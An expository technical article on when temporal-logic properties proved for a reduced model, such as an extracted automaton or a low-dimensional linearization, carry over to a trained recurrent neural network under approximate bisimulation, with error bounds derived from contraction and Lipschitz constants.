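# Which temporal-logic properties transfer across approximate bisimulation with bounded error

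## Trained networks, reduced models and temporal logic

A recurrent neural network has feedback connections. It reads a sequence one element at a time and keeps a hidden state, a vector of numbers that carries information from earlier elements to later ones. This makes it suitable for forecasting, text classification and controlling machines. Formal verification means proving that a system meets a precise specification on every possible run. This is hard for recurrent networks, so a common approach is to verify a smaller dynamical model whose outputs stay close to the network's. How much of the proof carries over to the network depends on how close the outputs are and on the kind of property proved.

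After training, the weights no longer change, and the network is an ordinary dynamical system in discrete time:

x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t)),  y(t) = g(x(t))

Here x(t) is the hidden state at step t, u(t) the input and y(t) the output; f is the update rule and g the readout. The initial state x(0) and the sequence of inputs determine all later states and outputs. In the simplest architecture, f(x, u) = σ(Ax + Bu) and g(x) = Cx, where A, B and C are matrices of learned weights and σ applies a squashing function such as tanh to each coordinate. LSTMs and GRUs have a more elaborate f but fit the same two equations. *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues, 2020) treats a network that accepts or rejects strings as the case where g takes only the values 0 and 1.

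A reduced model is a second system of the same kind,

z(t+1) = f̂(z(t), u(t)),  ŷ(t) = ĝ(z(t))

which receives the same inputs and has a simpler state: three coordinates where the network has a thousand, say, or a finite list of states where the network has a continuum.

### Where reduced models come from

Many reduced models began as attempts to understand a network. In *Opening the Black Box*, Sussillo and Barak (2012) searched for fixed points, states that the dynamics leave unchanged, by numerically minimizing the speed at which the state moves, starting from many states that the network visits while it performs its task. Near a fixed point the dynamics are almost linear, so the Jacobian matrix describes which small deviations die out and which grow. Their main example was a network of 1,000 units that remembers three bits, each set by brief pulses of +1 or −1. From 600 starting states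 the search found 26 fixed points. Eight were stable, one for each combination of the three bits, and most of the rest were saddles with a single unstable direction, which carry the state from one memory to another when a pulse flips a bit. *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019) applies the same search in discrete time, where a fixed point satisfies x ≈ f(x, 0).

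A list of fixed points cannot be run as a model. *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems* (2021) turns it into a working model by training, alongside the network, a system that moves from one linearization to the next. This approach is supported by the Hartman–Grobman theorem, which states that a nonlinear system near a well-behaved fixed point is qualitatively the same as its linearization. However, the theorem gives no numerical bound on the distance between the two outputs.

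Another route is projection onto a few dimensions. *Dynamical phases of short-term memory mechanisms in RNNs* (2025) relies on the fact that if the matrix of recurrent weights has low rank K, then K latent variables are enough to describe the computation of all N neurons. Tamura and Tanaka (2026), in *From Redundancy to Minimality*, simplify networks without reducing the number of hidden coordinates. Their networks are linear except for a few units that switch on and off, and each on-off pattern defines a region in which the dynamics are exactly linear. They replace switching units with linear ones, which merges regions, and reject any merger that would put two fixed points in one region. They state that the simplified graph of regions does not guarantee that a network with that graph will reproduce the original dynamics, so they retrain and test each candidate.

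The most drastic simplification is a finite automaton, a machine with finitely many states and a fixed table of transitions. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (2017) reports over 99% agreement between automaton and network, for networks whose behaviour a small automaton can capture. Khmelnitsky and colleagues interleave extraction with verification. A learning algorithm queries the network and proposes an automaton, and a model checker looks for a string that the automaton accepts and the specification forbids. They run any such string on the network. If the network accepts it too, they have found a real fault; otherwise, the string goes back to the learner as a correction. If the checker finds no such string, they compare the automaton with the network on random samples, so a verdict that the network meets the specification holds only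 up to a small probability of error. Agreement of this sort is a frequency over many strings and does not limit how wrong the automaton can be about a particular one.

A reduced model with three coordinates or fifty states avoids most of the difficulties of verifying the network directly. Model checking explores all executions of a discrete model and either confirms the specification or returns a run that violates it (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026, *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*), but a hidden state with real coordinates has no finite list of states to explore. Some methods instead compute bounds on everything the network could do. Their main obstacle is that approximation errors pass through the recurrent connections and can accumulate over time (Lin and Hong, 2026, *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement*).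 Other methods divide the hidden space into cells, but the number of cells grows exponentially with the dimension of the space. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this as the reason why automata extracted in that way have been used only for small networks.

### Statements about behaviour over time

The record of one run is a trace, the sequence of outputs y(0), y(1), y(2) and so on. Temporal logics are languages for statements about traces. The basic one is linear-time temporal logic (LTL), which the computer scientist Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977. It starts from propositions that are true or false at each step and adds operators for time. Write (y, t) ⊨ φ for "the trace y satisfies the formula φ at time t". Then:

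- (y, t) ⊨ **always** φ when (y, t′) ⊨ φ for every t′ ≥ t.
- (y, t) ⊨ **eventually** φ when (y, t′) ⊨ φ for at least one t′ ≥ t.
- (y, t) ⊨ φ **until** ψ when there is a t′ ≥ t with (y, t′) ⊨ ψ, and (y, t″) ⊨ φ for every t″ from t up to but not including t′.

LTL also has "not", "and", "or", "implies" and "next", where "next φ" holds if φ holds one step later. "Eventually" and "always" are defined from "until", with "eventually φ" short for "true until φ" and "always φ" short for "not eventually not φ". A trace satisfies a formula if the formula holds at time 0 of the trace, and a system satisfies a formula if all its traces do.

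Metric temporal logic (MTL) adds time limits. In "eventually[0,10] φ" the time t′ must lie between t and t + 10, and the same kind of interval can go on "always" and "until". Signal temporal logic (STL) goes on to replace the propositions by conditions on real numbers. Maler and Ničković, in *Monitoring Properties of Analog and Mixed-Signal Circuits*, use conditions that compare a signal with a constant; a slightly more general form is the predicate h(y) ≥ 0, where h is any real-valued function of the output. (Their "until" is also a little different, in that φ need not hold at time t itself.)

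For the first output y₁ of the three-bit memory, "the output never leaves the range from −1.5 to 1.5" is the formula always (1.5 − |y₁| ≥ 0). "The output reaches 0.9 within ten steps" is eventually[0,10] (y₁ − 0.9 ≥ 0). "The output stays at 0.9 or more until a negative pulse arrives" is (y₁ − 0.9 ≥ 0) until (negative pulse), which also requires the pulse to arrive. The pulse is part of the input, but both systems receive the same inputs, so one can store the latest input in each system's state and read it out as an extra output on which they agree exactly.

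Operators can nest. Maler and Ničković give a requirement from circuit design: a signal must always stay below 6 in absolute value, and whenever a trigger rises, the signal must within 600 time units drop below 1 and stay there for at least 300. With y for the signal, this becomes

always ( |y| < 6 and ( trigger rises → eventually[0,600] always[0,300] |y| < 1 ) )

Under these definitions, a signal either satisfies a condition or fails it. A signal that peaks at 5.999 and one that stays at zero both satisfy the first condition, while a signal that peaks at 6.001 fails it. STL has a second semantics that gives the numerical margin by which a signal satisfies or fails a condition. We will need this margin to compare two nearby systems.

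### Safety and liveness

*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gave the now-standard definitions of safety and liveness, treating properties as sets of infinite sequences. A property is a safety property if every sequence that violates it has a finite prefix that no continuation can make satisfy it. "The output never leaves the range" is a safety property, because once the output has left the range, nothing that happens later can make the property true. A property is a liveness property if every finite sequence has some continuation that satisfies it. "The output eventually reaches 0.9", with no deadline, is a liveness property, because the output could still reach 0.9 after any finite wait.

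Alpern and Schneider count "every request is eventually answered", or always (request → eventually answer), as pure liveness, although the leading "always" makes it look like a mixture of safety and liveness. It meets their definition of liveness because an answer may still follow any finite wait. With a deadline, as in "every request is answered within ten steps", it becomes a safety property, because nothing later can undo the violation once ten steps pass without an answer.

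An "until" formula combines a safety property with a liveness property. Take "the output stays at or above 0.9 until the pulse arrives". A trace violates this at an identifiable step if the output drops below 0.9 before the pulse, but there is no such step if the output stays up and the pulse never arrives. Ničković (2008), in *Checking Timed and Hybrid Properties*, separates the two parts by rewriting "p until q" as "p unless q" together with "eventually q", where "unless" drops the demand that q ever happens. A request formula also combines the two once it restricts what may happen during the wait, as in "after every request the alarm stays silent until the answer comes". Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Proving the safety part requires an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that each step preserves,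 while proving the liveness part requires an argument that progress cannot stall forever.

### Exact bisimulation

The classical way to transfer a proof from one system to another is to show that the two match step by step. *Approximation Metrics for Discrete and Continuous Systems* (Girard and Pappas, 2007) gives a definition that covers both finite machines and real-valued dynamics. A relation between the states of two systems is a bisimulation if any two related states x and z have identical outputs, and if every move from x under some input has a counterpart from z under the same input that leads to related states again, and conversely. If the matching is required in only one direction, the relation is a simulation. The systems are bisimilar if each initial state of either one has a related initial state in the other. Bisimilar systems have exactly the same traces, so every LTL, MTL or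 STL formula holds on both systems or on neither. Deterministic systems, such as trained networks with fixed initial states, are also bisimilar whenever they give the same outputs for the same inputs.

Some reductions are exact. Suppose the recurrent weights factor as A = MNᵀ, where M and N have only K columns, and the output depends on x only through z = Nᵀx. Then z(t+1) = Nᵀσ(Mz(t) + Bu(t)), and relating each x to Nᵀx gives a bisimulation between the n-dimensional network and a K-dimensional system. But this requires a weight matrix of exactly low rank, which networks rarely have unless someone built them that way. *Uniqueness of Weights for Recurrent Nets*, by Albertini and Sontag, gives another exact reduction, which removes units that influence the output neither directly nor through other units.

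Outside such cases, a smaller exact copy is unlikely to exist. In *Identifiability of Discrete-Time Neural Networks*, Albertini and Sontag studied networks whose activation function is odd and meets some mild conditions, such as tanh. They proved that, for all but an exceptional set of weights, two such networks that start from the zero state and have the same input-output behaviour must have the same number of units, and the same weights up to the order of the units and some changes of sign. A typical network therefore has no smaller exact copy of the same form. The theorem does not rule out copies of other forms, as the low-rank example shows, but the usual candidates fail. A finite automaton has finitely many output values, while the network generally has infinitely many. A linearization agrees with tanh at the fixed point but differs from it elsewhere, and even a difference in the tenth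 decimal place violates a relation that requires identical outputs.

Girard and Pappas concluded that exact relations limit how far a system can be compressed, and that relations allowing an explicit error permit much more compression. Prabhakar (2021) found the same trade-off for neural networks in *Bisimulations for Neural Network Reduction*, where exact bisimulation yields a smaller, equivalent network and an approximate version reduces the network further but introduces a measurable deviation.

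When the reduced model's outputs only approximate the network's, a temporal-logic formula can be true of one and false of the other. Ničković draws two signals that lie close together, one of which satisfies "always x > 0" while the other does not. For example, suppose the reduced model's output stays at 0.01 forever and the network's output is within 0.02 of it at every step. The reduced model satisfies "always y > 0", but the network's output could be −0.005 for the whole run. The network still satisfies "always y > −1", because its output cannot fall below −0.01. We therefore need to determine which statements proved of the reduced model are also true of the network, given only that their outputs are close.

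## Approximate bisimulation and what its error bound covers

Girard and Pappas relax exact bisimulation only by allowing the outputs of related states to differ by up to ε. Every move of either system must still have a matching move in the other that leads to related states, so the outputs stay within ε of each other at every later step.

### The definition

The definition applies to metric transition systems. Such a system has states, some of them initial, and a transition relation that specifies which states can follow a given state under each label. It also maps each state to an output and has a metric (a measure of distance) on states and on outputs. For a trained network, the labels are the inputs u, and f(x, u) is the only successor of x under u. The two systems being compared must have the same labels and output space.

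Let d be the metric on outputs. A relation R between the states x of one system and the states z of another is an ε-approximate bisimulation if every pair (x, z) in R meets three conditions:

1. d(g(x), ĝ(z)) ≤ ε.
2. For every move from x to some x′ under a label u, there is a move from z to some z′ under the same u such that (x′, z′) is in R.
3. For every move from z to some z′ under a label u, there is a move from x to some x′ under the same u such that (x′, z′) is in R.

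As in the exact case, R must also relate each initial state of either system to an initial state of the other. If it does, the two systems are approximately bisimilar with precision ε. Without this requirement, the empty relation would qualify for any two systems. Girard and Pappas put no metric on the labels, so the inputs must match exactly, and the definition excludes a reduced model that takes rounded inputs.

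For deterministic systems, conditions 2 and 3 reduce to a single condition, as Coppola, Schnitzer and colleagues (2025) note in *Existence and Synthesis of Multi-Resolution Approximate Bisimulations for Continuous-State Dynamical Systems*. Whenever R contains (x, z), it must also contain the pair of their successors. If the systems have inputs, R must contain (f(x, u), f̂(z, u)) for every input u.

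The bound on traces follows by induction. For any run x(0), x(1), x(2), … of the first system, some initial state z(0) of the second is related to x(0). Condition 2 then gives a z(1) related to x(1), a z(2) related to x(2), and so on, and condition 1 applies to each pair. So for every trace of one system, the other has a trace under the same inputs whose outputs stay within ε at every step, however long the run. Girard and Pappas state this theorem in *Approximate Bisimulations for Constrained Linear Systems*. The bound only compares outputs at the same step, so if the network's output jumps from 0 to 1 and the reduced model's output makes the same jump one step later, the precision cannot be better than 1. Some other relations also tolerate shifts in time.

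### One direction is enough for a proof

An approximate simulation keeps condition 1 and only one of the two matching conditions. If every move of the network has a counterpart in the reduced model, the reduced model approximately simulates the network, and every network trace has a reduced-model trace within ε of it. Proving a property of all network traces requires only this direction. The opposite direction limits the behavior that the reduced model can add to the network's.

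Peper, Gast and colleagues (2026), in *S³*, treat the two directions of error separately when they replace a dynamical system with a finite model whose states are cells of the state space. Their construction makes the forward error zero, meaning that every run of the real system passes through cells that the finite model also visits. They then try to reduce the reverse error, which measures how far the finite model's extra runs stray from real ones. A proof that succeeds on the finite model is still correct when the reverse error is large, but proofs can fail because an extra run may violate a property that every real run satisfies.

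*Observer-based correct-by-design controller synthesis* (Haesaert, Van den Hof and Abate, 2015) uses a looser simulation relation, in which the matching system may respond with a different input. This suits controller design, where someone chooses the input. It is too loose to describe how a network responds to given inputs, because it could compare the network's run on one input sequence with the reduced model's run on another.

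### Four distances between systems

Two systems may be approximately bisimilar with many different precisions. The bisimulation distance is the infimum of these precisions. Girard and Pappas place it at the top of a hierarchy of four distances.

The weakest distance compares reachable sets, the sets of all outputs that the systems can produce. It is the smallest ε for which every reachable output of one system lies within ε of a reachable output of the other. This is enough for some safety proofs. By a theorem in *Approximate Bisimulation and Discretization of Hybrid CSP* (2016), if the second system's reachable set stays more than ε away from the unsafe outputs, the first system is safe. But reachable sets don't record the order of outputs. A system that emits 0, 1, 0, 1, … and one that emits 1, 0, 1, 0, … have the same reachable set, although their outputs differ by 1 at every step.

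The trace distance compares whole runs. For each trace of one system, take the trace of the other under the same inputs that comes closest, and measure the largest gap between the two over all steps. The trace distance is the worst result over all traces of both systems:

max { sup_y inf_ŷ sup_t d(y(t), ŷ(t)),  sup_ŷ inf_y sup_t d(y(t), ŷ(t)) }

The simulation distance, which requires step-by-step matching in one direction, and the bisimulation distance, which requires it in both, rank above the trace distance. Each distance is at least as large as those below it, provided the directions match. For example, a one-directional simulation distance is an upper bound on the trace distance in the same direction.

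Temporal-logic formulas describe traces, so the trace distance is what matters for transferring them. It is also hard to compute. Girard (2013) explains in *Symbolic Control of Incrementally Stable Systems* that choosing the matching trace may require knowing the entire trace to be matched, including its future. Bisimulation avoids this because the match is chosen one transition at a time.

For deterministic systems, the trace distance equals the bisimulation distance. Suppose each system has one initial state and exactly one successor for each state and input. Each input sequence then produces one run of each system, with outputs y and ŷ, and the trace distance D is the supremum of d(y(t), ŷ(t)) over all input sequences and all t. Let R contain every pair of states that the two systems reach under the same finite input sequence. The outputs of such a pair differ by at most D, and applying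 the same input to both states leads to another pair in R. R is therefore a D-approximate bisimulation, so the bisimulation distance is at most D. It is also at least D, because the bisimulation distance is always an upper bound on the trace distance.

Most trained networks fit this case, since they start from a fixed hidden state and the label records the input. The argument works for one fixed input sequence and for all input sequences at once. It fails for a network that may start anywhere in a range of hidden states, because the best match for a starting state may depend on later inputs. It also fails if something the label doesn't record affects the network, such as injected noise or an unmeasured disturbance. *A Modal Characterization of Alternating Approximate Bisimilarity* (Zhang and Zhu, 2012) studies a version of the relation for control systems with disturbances, in which the controller's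 choices and the disturbance's are treated as moves by separate players.

### Equal traces, different moments of choice

Girard gives a small example in which the two distances differ. Both systems take two steps, with the same label throughout, and then repeat their last output forever.

- **Late choice:** the system starts at 0 and moves to a state with output 1. From there it goes to 2 or to 4.
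- **Early choice:** the system starts at 0 and moves to one of two states, both with output 1. One of them leads only to 2, the other only to 4.

Both systems have exactly the traces 0, 1, 2, 2, … and 0, 1, 4, 4, …, so the trace distance is zero. A bisimulation must relate the two initial states. If the early-choice system moves to the state that leads only to 2, the late-choice system can only match this by moving to its middle state, so the bisimulation must also relate these two states. From there, the late-choice system can move to 4, but the early-choice system can only move to 2. These outputs differ by 2, so ε must be at least 2. Relating all states that occur at the same step works with ε = 2, so the bisimulation distance is exactly 2.

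The late-choice system simulates the early-choice one with no error, since it can choose its branch after the early-choice system has chosen. The gap comes only from the other direction, where the early-choice system must choose before the branch it has to match is determined.

Every LTL, MTL or STL formula has the same verdict on both systems, whatever their bisimulation distance. A small distance is therefore sufficient for transfer but not necessary, and for nondeterministic systems the distance can greatly overstate the error. The two systems do differ on statements about what remains possible. "Whenever the output is 1, the system can still reach 4" is true of the late-choice system and false of the early-choice one, but none of the three logics can express it because it is not a statement about individual traces.

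The example also shows why the equality for deterministic systems depends on the definition of "deterministic". *Linear and Branching System Metrics* (2005) contains the opposite result, that trace and branching distances do not coincide for deterministic metric transition systems. For example, requiring only that the successors of a state have different outputs does not guarantee equality. If the two middle outputs of the early-choice system are changed to 0.9 and 1.1, each state's successors have different outputs, but the trace distance to the late-choice system is 0.1 and the bisimulation distance is still 2. The proof above needs the stronger condition in Girard and Pappas that the system has a single initial state and each state has at most one successor under each label.

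### Bisimulation functions

To use the definition one has to produce a relation, and for systems with real-valued states nobody can list its pairs. Girard and Pappas obtain it from a bisimulation function, a function V that assigns a non-negative number to each pair of states and satisfies:

1. V(x, z) ≥ d(g(x), ĝ(z)).
2. For every move from x to x′ there is a move from z to z′ under the same label with V(x′, z′) ≤ V(x, z).
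3. The same holds with the two systems exchanged.

For any ε, the set R of pairs with V(x, z) ≤ ε is an ε-approximate bisimulation. By the first condition, the outputs of each pair in R differ by at most ε. If x moves to x′, the second condition guarantees that z can move to some z′ with V(x′, z′) ≤ V(x, z) ≤ ε, so the new pair is also in R. The third condition guarantees the same for moves of z. If each system has a single initial state, the systems are approximately bisimilar with precision V(x(0), z(0)). The method resembles a Lyapunov proof of stability, which uses a function whose value never rises along a run.

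Girard and Pappas give a one-dimensional, continuous-time example. The first system is ẋ = −x + u, where u is an unknown disturbance between 0 and 1, and the second is ż = −z. Each system outputs its state. The difference e = x − z obeys ė = −e + u. Because u is between 0 and 1, e decreases when it is above 1 and increases when it is negative. So |e| falls whenever it is above 1, and can never rise from below 1 to above it. This makes V(x, z) = max(|x − z|, 1) a bisimulation function, where the constant 1 covers the lasting difference that the disturbance causes and |x − z| covers the part that dies out. If both systems start at the same point, the precision is 1. No smaller value works, because a disturbance held at u = 1 drives the difference arbitrarily close to 1. If they start 3 apart, the precision is 3.

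Girard and Pappas prove that any two asymptotically stable linear systems with bounded inputs and bounded sets of initial states are approximately bisimilar with some finite precision. For example, an output that decays from 100 to zero and an output that is always zero are approximately bisimilar with precision 100, the gap between their initial values. Saying that two systems are approximately bisimilar is therefore almost uninformative unless the precision is given.

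For deterministic systems, the smallest possible V(x, z) is the largest output difference that can occur at the current step or any later one, starting from the pair (x, z). Peper and colleagues define their simulation function this way, as a supremum over all steps and all runs of the finite model. Every other bisimulation function is at least as large, so using one that is easier to find can mean accepting a looser ε. *Model Order Reduction from Data with Certification* (2025) uses the one-directional counterpart, a simulation function, to bound the output error of reduced models for linear systems whose matrices are unknown. For a trained network, finding V usually depends on how strongly the update rule contracts differences between states.

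### Other kinds of closeness

Papers that fit a reduced model to a network usually report an average error on test data. Like the agreement rates of extracted automata, this average doesn't bound the error in any single case. A model that is exact on 9,999 steps out of 10,000 and wrong by 5 on the remaining one has a mean absolute error of 0.0005, but its precision is no better than 5. That one step can determine whether the formula "the output never leaves the range" holds. Peper and colleagues note that simulation distances have drawbacks as training objectives, including their focus on the worst case, their computational demands and their lack of a gradient, so they optimize a smooth substitute and use the distance itself to evaluate the result. Classical model reduction often bounds the L2 norm of the error, which is the square root of its squared size integrated over time. Girard and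 Pappas argue that only the largest error over time makes sense for safety verification, since a large, brief error adds little to the integral. Test data also cover only a sample of input sequences, while the relation must hold for all of them.

A small one-step prediction error also doesn't guarantee a small error over many steps. To measure the one-step error, one places the reduced model in the state that corresponds to the network's current state, runs both for one step and compares the results. During verification, the reduced model continues from its own previous state, so its errors carry over. Suppose a network holds a stored value unchanged and the reduced model adds 0.001 to it at each step. The one-step error is always 0.001, but after 1,000 steps the outputs differ by 1, and the gap keeps growing. Contraction keeps the gap bounded. If each step multiplies the existing error by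 at most some c < 1 and adds at most η, an error that starts at or below η/(1 − c) never exceeds that value. With η = 0.001 and c = 0.9, the bound is 0.01 for all time. Xing, Raghavan and colleagues (2026), in *Approximate Simulation-Based Verification of Compatibility of the Friedkin-Johnsen Model with Binary Observations*, prove a bound of this form for a model in which people repeatedly average other people's opinions with their own initial one. Without contraction, their lemma gives only the step-by-step inequality, which does not imply a bound for all time.

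Two systems can stay close up to a finite horizon even when they cannot stay close for all time. Coppola and colleagues study the system that doubles its state at each step. On the interval from 1 to 16, a finite model with 16 states achieves precision 1. The relation only has to hold briefly there, because no run stays in the interval for more than four steps. On the unbounded domain from 1 upwards, no abstraction that merges states achieves any finite precision. If one abstract state stands for two real states a distance r apart, the real states are 2ᵗr apart after t steps. Keeping both within ε of the same abstract output would require 2ᵗr ≤ 2ε for every t, which is false for large t. A model that never merges states avoids this problem but provides no compression. Coppola and colleagues instead let the permitted error grow with the state. For linear systems with unstable parts, Girard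 and Pappas require an exact bisimulation between those parts and allow errors only in the stable remainder. A finite-horizon bound is still useful for a formula with deadlines, since "the output reaches 0.9 within ten steps" depends only on the steps up to the tenth.

Finally, the relation places no limit on the distance between hidden states, which may not even have the same number of coordinates. Renumbering a network's units can move its hidden vector a long way without changing any output. If the readout is discontinuous, close hidden states can also produce outputs that are not close. In the setting that Xing and colleagues study, an observer sees only whether each opinion reaches a threshold. With the threshold at 0.5, opinions of 0.499 and 0.501 produce different outputs, while 0.51 and 0.99 produce the same one. Xing and colleagues therefore add to their definition a requirement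 that the opinions themselves be close. Under the ordinary definition, statements about a hidden unit transfer only if one includes that unit in the output, and the reduced model must then reproduce it to within ε.

### Errors add along a chain

Exact bisimilarity is transitive, but approximate bisimilarity with a fixed ε is not. Zhang and Zhu show this with three states that each repeat forever and whose outputs are spaced like the numbers 1, 2 and 3. The first and second states are bisimilar with precision 1, and so are the second and third, but the outputs of the first and third are 2 apart, so they are not. Zhang and Zhu state the example for their version with disturbances, but the example contains no disturbances. One therefore cannot sort states into classes of "the same up to ε", as one can with exact bisimulation.

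When two approximate bisimulations are chained, their error bounds add. Suppose R₁ relates a network to a reduced model with precision ε₁, and R₂ relates the reduced model to an automaton with precision ε₂. The composed relation pairs a network state x with an automaton state q whenever some reduced-model state z has (x, z) in R₁ and (z, q) in R₂. By the triangle inequality, the outputs of x and q differ by at most ε₁ + ε₂. If x moves to x′, then z has a matching move to some z′, and q has a matching move to some q′, so (x′, q′) is also in the composed relation. The same argument in reverse matches each move of q with a move of x. If ε₁ = 0.03 and ε₂ = 0.05, the automaton's outputs stay within 0.08 of the network's.

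In general, no bound smaller than the sum holds. Girard's example has a third system, which emits 0, 1, 3 without any choice. It is at bisimulation distance 1 from both the late-choice system and the early-choice system, which are at distance 2 from each other. In a particular chain the errors may partly cancel, and comparing the network directly with the automaton would then give a smaller bound. But that comparison would require analyzing the full network, which the intermediate model was meant to avoid.

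One-directional simulation requires every link to point the same way, so the reduced model must simulate the network and the automaton must simulate the reduced model. The second link has zero forward error if the automaton's states are cells, built so that every run of the reduced model stays inside the cells that some run of the automaton visits. The network's outputs then stay within 0.03 of those cells. With this construction, the proof must hold for every output in each visited cell and for every run of the automaton, including those that the reduced model lacks.

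## How an error bound is established for a trained recurrent network

Proving approximate bisimulation requires a specific value of ε. For a trained recurrent network, the derivation usually starts with the largest error the reduced model makes in one step and the largest factor by which the network's update can magnify a difference between two hidden states.

### How errors accumulate

The two hidden states usually have different dimensions, so comparing them requires a map P that turns each state z of the reduced model into a state P(z) of the network. If the reduced model has three coordinates, P might lay them out along three directions in the network's state space. The state error at step t is e(t) = ‖x(t) − P(z(t))‖. Suppose that two inequalities hold for all states and inputs:

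- ‖f(x, u) − f(x′, u)‖ ≤ λ‖x − x′‖
- ‖f(P(z), u) − P(f̂(z, u))‖ ≤ η

The number λ is a Lipschitz constant of the update, a limit on how much the update can magnify a change in the state. The number η limits the one-step error when the network starts at P(z). By the triangle inequality,

e(t+1) ≤ ‖f(x(t), u(t)) − f(P(z(t)), u(t))‖ + ‖f(P(z(t)), u(t)) − P(f̂(z(t), u(t)))‖ ≤ λe(t) + η

If both systems start from matching states, e(0) = 0. Then e(1) ≤ η, e(2) ≤ λη + η, and in general

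e(t) ≤ η(1 + λ + … + λ^(t−1)) = η(1 − λ^t)/(1 − λ)

For λ = 1 the sum is ηt. An initial error e(0) adds λ^t e(0). With η = 0.01, the bound depends heavily on λ:

| | after 10 steps | after 50 steps | after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.9 | 0.065 | 0.099 | 0.100 |
| λ = 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| λ = 1.1 | 0.16 | 11.6 | 1,378 |

For λ = 0.9 the bound never exceeds 0.01/(1 − 0.9) = 0.1. For λ = 1.1 it passes 2 at step 32 and is useless from then on, because the values of a tanh unit lie between −1 and 1 and so cannot differ by more than 2.

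Suppose the readout g magnifies differences between states by at most a factor of ℓ, and the two readouts differ by at most κ on matching states. The outputs then differ by at most ℓe(t) + κ. For λ < 1, let r = η/(1 − λ) and let R contain every pair with ‖x − P(z)‖ ≤ r. Each step takes a pair in R to a pair in R, because λr + η = r. So R is an approximate bisimulation with precision ε = ℓr + κ, provided it relates the initial states.

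No smaller bound follows from λ and η alone. If the network is x(t+1) = λx(t) and the reduced model is z(t+1) = λz(t) + η, the error equals the bound at every step. In practice, one-step errors often have different signs and partly cancel, but proving a smaller bound requires excluding the case in which they all have the same sign.

One can also map network states to reduced states. The derivation then uses the Lipschitz constant of the reduced model, which is easier to compute, but η must cover all the states that the network visits. *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026) proves a lemma of this kind for feedforward networks. In the final bound, each layer's local error is multiplied by the Lipschitz constants of all later layers in the replacement network. A recurrent network that runs for T steps is a feedforward network with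 T identical layers, for which the lemma reduces to the formula above.

For continuous-time networks built to imitate a known system, *Synthesis of recurrent neural networks for dynamical system simulation* (Trischler and D'Eleuterio, 2015) uses a theorem by Funahashi and Nakamura to bound the error up to time T by (2E/K)(e^(KT) − 1), where E is the network's largest error in approximating the system's velocity field and K is the Lipschitz constant of that field. The paper reports that its networks do much better than this bound. The bound is loose partly because K measures how fast the velocity changes with the state, but not whether that change pushes runs together or apart. For example, the system ẋ = −x has K = 1, so at T = 10 the bound is about 44,000 times E, but its runs approach each other, and a velocity error of at most E can never shift them by more than E.

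### Contraction and incremental stability

The accumulation formula gives a bound for all time only if λ < 1, which means that the network is contracting. A somewhat weaker property, used in *State dimension reduction of recurrent equilibrium networks with contraction and robustness preservation* (Shakib, 2025), is also enough. It lets differences between two runs under the same input grow for a while before they die out, but requires that ‖x(t) − x′(t)‖ ≤ τα^t‖x(0) − x′(0)‖ for some τ > 0 and some α between 0 and 1.

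The error bound under this definition comes from comparing runs that follow the reduced model up to step s and the network afterwards. Changing s by one changes the state by at most η at the switch and by at most τηα^k after k more steps. Summing these changes over all values of s gives a state error of at most τη/(1 − α).

Without some property of this kind, a small η does not imply a bound for all time. In the earlier example of a stored value, λ = 1 and the reduced model drifts without limit. Exceptions need extra information about the errors. For example, an exact reduction has η = 0 and works for any λ.

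Contraction conflicts with long-term memory because all runs of a contracting network under the same input converge, which erases the effect of the initial state. Sussillo and Barak's three-bit memory network has eight stable states, so it cannot be contracting on its whole state space. A bound for such a network has to use contraction near each stable state and treat the transitions between them separately.

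For the simple architecture x(t+1) = σ(Ax(t) + Bu(t)), the crudest test is whether the spectral norm of A, the largest factor by which A stretches a vector, is below 1. A norm below 1 guarantees contraction when σ never magnifies differences, as with tanh and ReLU, but many contracting networks fail the test. For example, a network of two tanh units, each with weight 0.5 onto itself, and a weight of 2 from the second unit to the first, has a spectral norm of about 2.12. Measuring the first coordinate in units ten times as large reduces the norm to 0.61, so the network is contracting in the rescaled norm. However, an output that reads the first unit directly then has ℓ = 10, so ε is larger than one would expect from the 0.61 alone.

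Better tests search for a suitable rescaling. *An incremental input-to-state stability condition* (D'Amico, La Bella and Farina, 2022) gives one that covers several common recurrent architectures, including echo state networks, whose recurrent weights are random and fixed. When every unit has a nonlinear activation with slope at most 1 in absolute value, the test requires a diagonal matrix D with positive entries such that AᵀDA − D is negative definite. A standard solver for linear matrix inequalities can search for D. LSTMs and GRUs multiply signals in their gates, so they do not have this form and need separate conditions.

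The property that D'Amico and colleagues establish, incremental input-to-state stability, also covers runs with different inputs. It requires

‖x(t) − x′(t)‖ ≤ β(‖x(0) − x′(0)‖, t) + γ(sup ‖u − u′‖)

where β shrinks to zero over time and γ is an increasing function with γ(0) = 0. If one adds the reduced model's one-step errors to the network as an extra input, and the network is incrementally stable with respect to that input, the state error from equal starts is at most γ(η). The bound need not be proportional to η, which makes this property more general than contraction at a fixed rate.

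Sharper conditions appeared in 2026. Gokhale, Proskurnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Contracting Neural Networks*, exploit the fact that tanh, ReLU and the sigmoid never decrease. For such activations, a network contracts with factor ρ if there are a positive definite matrix S and a positive diagonal matrix D for which the block matrix

[ −ρ²S  AᵀD ; DA  S − 2D ]

is negative semidefinite. Their corresponding condition for activations that may also decrease is equivalent to the diagonal test above. Every weight matrix that passes the diagonal test also passes the one for non-decreasing activations, but not conversely.

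The two conditions differ for a two-unit network in which both units receive a(x₁ − x₂) plus some input. The diagonal test allows for one activation rising while the other falls. A change of δ in x₁ − x₂ could then become 2aδ one step later, so the test requires a < 0.5. With tanh, both activations move in the same direction, so their changes partly cancel and x₁ − x₂ changes by at most aδ. The newer condition therefore accepts every a between 0 and 1.

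Gokhale and colleagues also prove that their discrete-time conditions imply the continuous-time ones, but the converse fails. The unit ẋ = −x + tanh(−5x) is contracting because both terms pull runs together, whereas x(t+1) = tanh(−5x(t)) magnifies small differences near zero by a factor of 5. A certificate that a continuous-time network is contracting therefore does not guarantee that a discrete-time network with the same weights is too.

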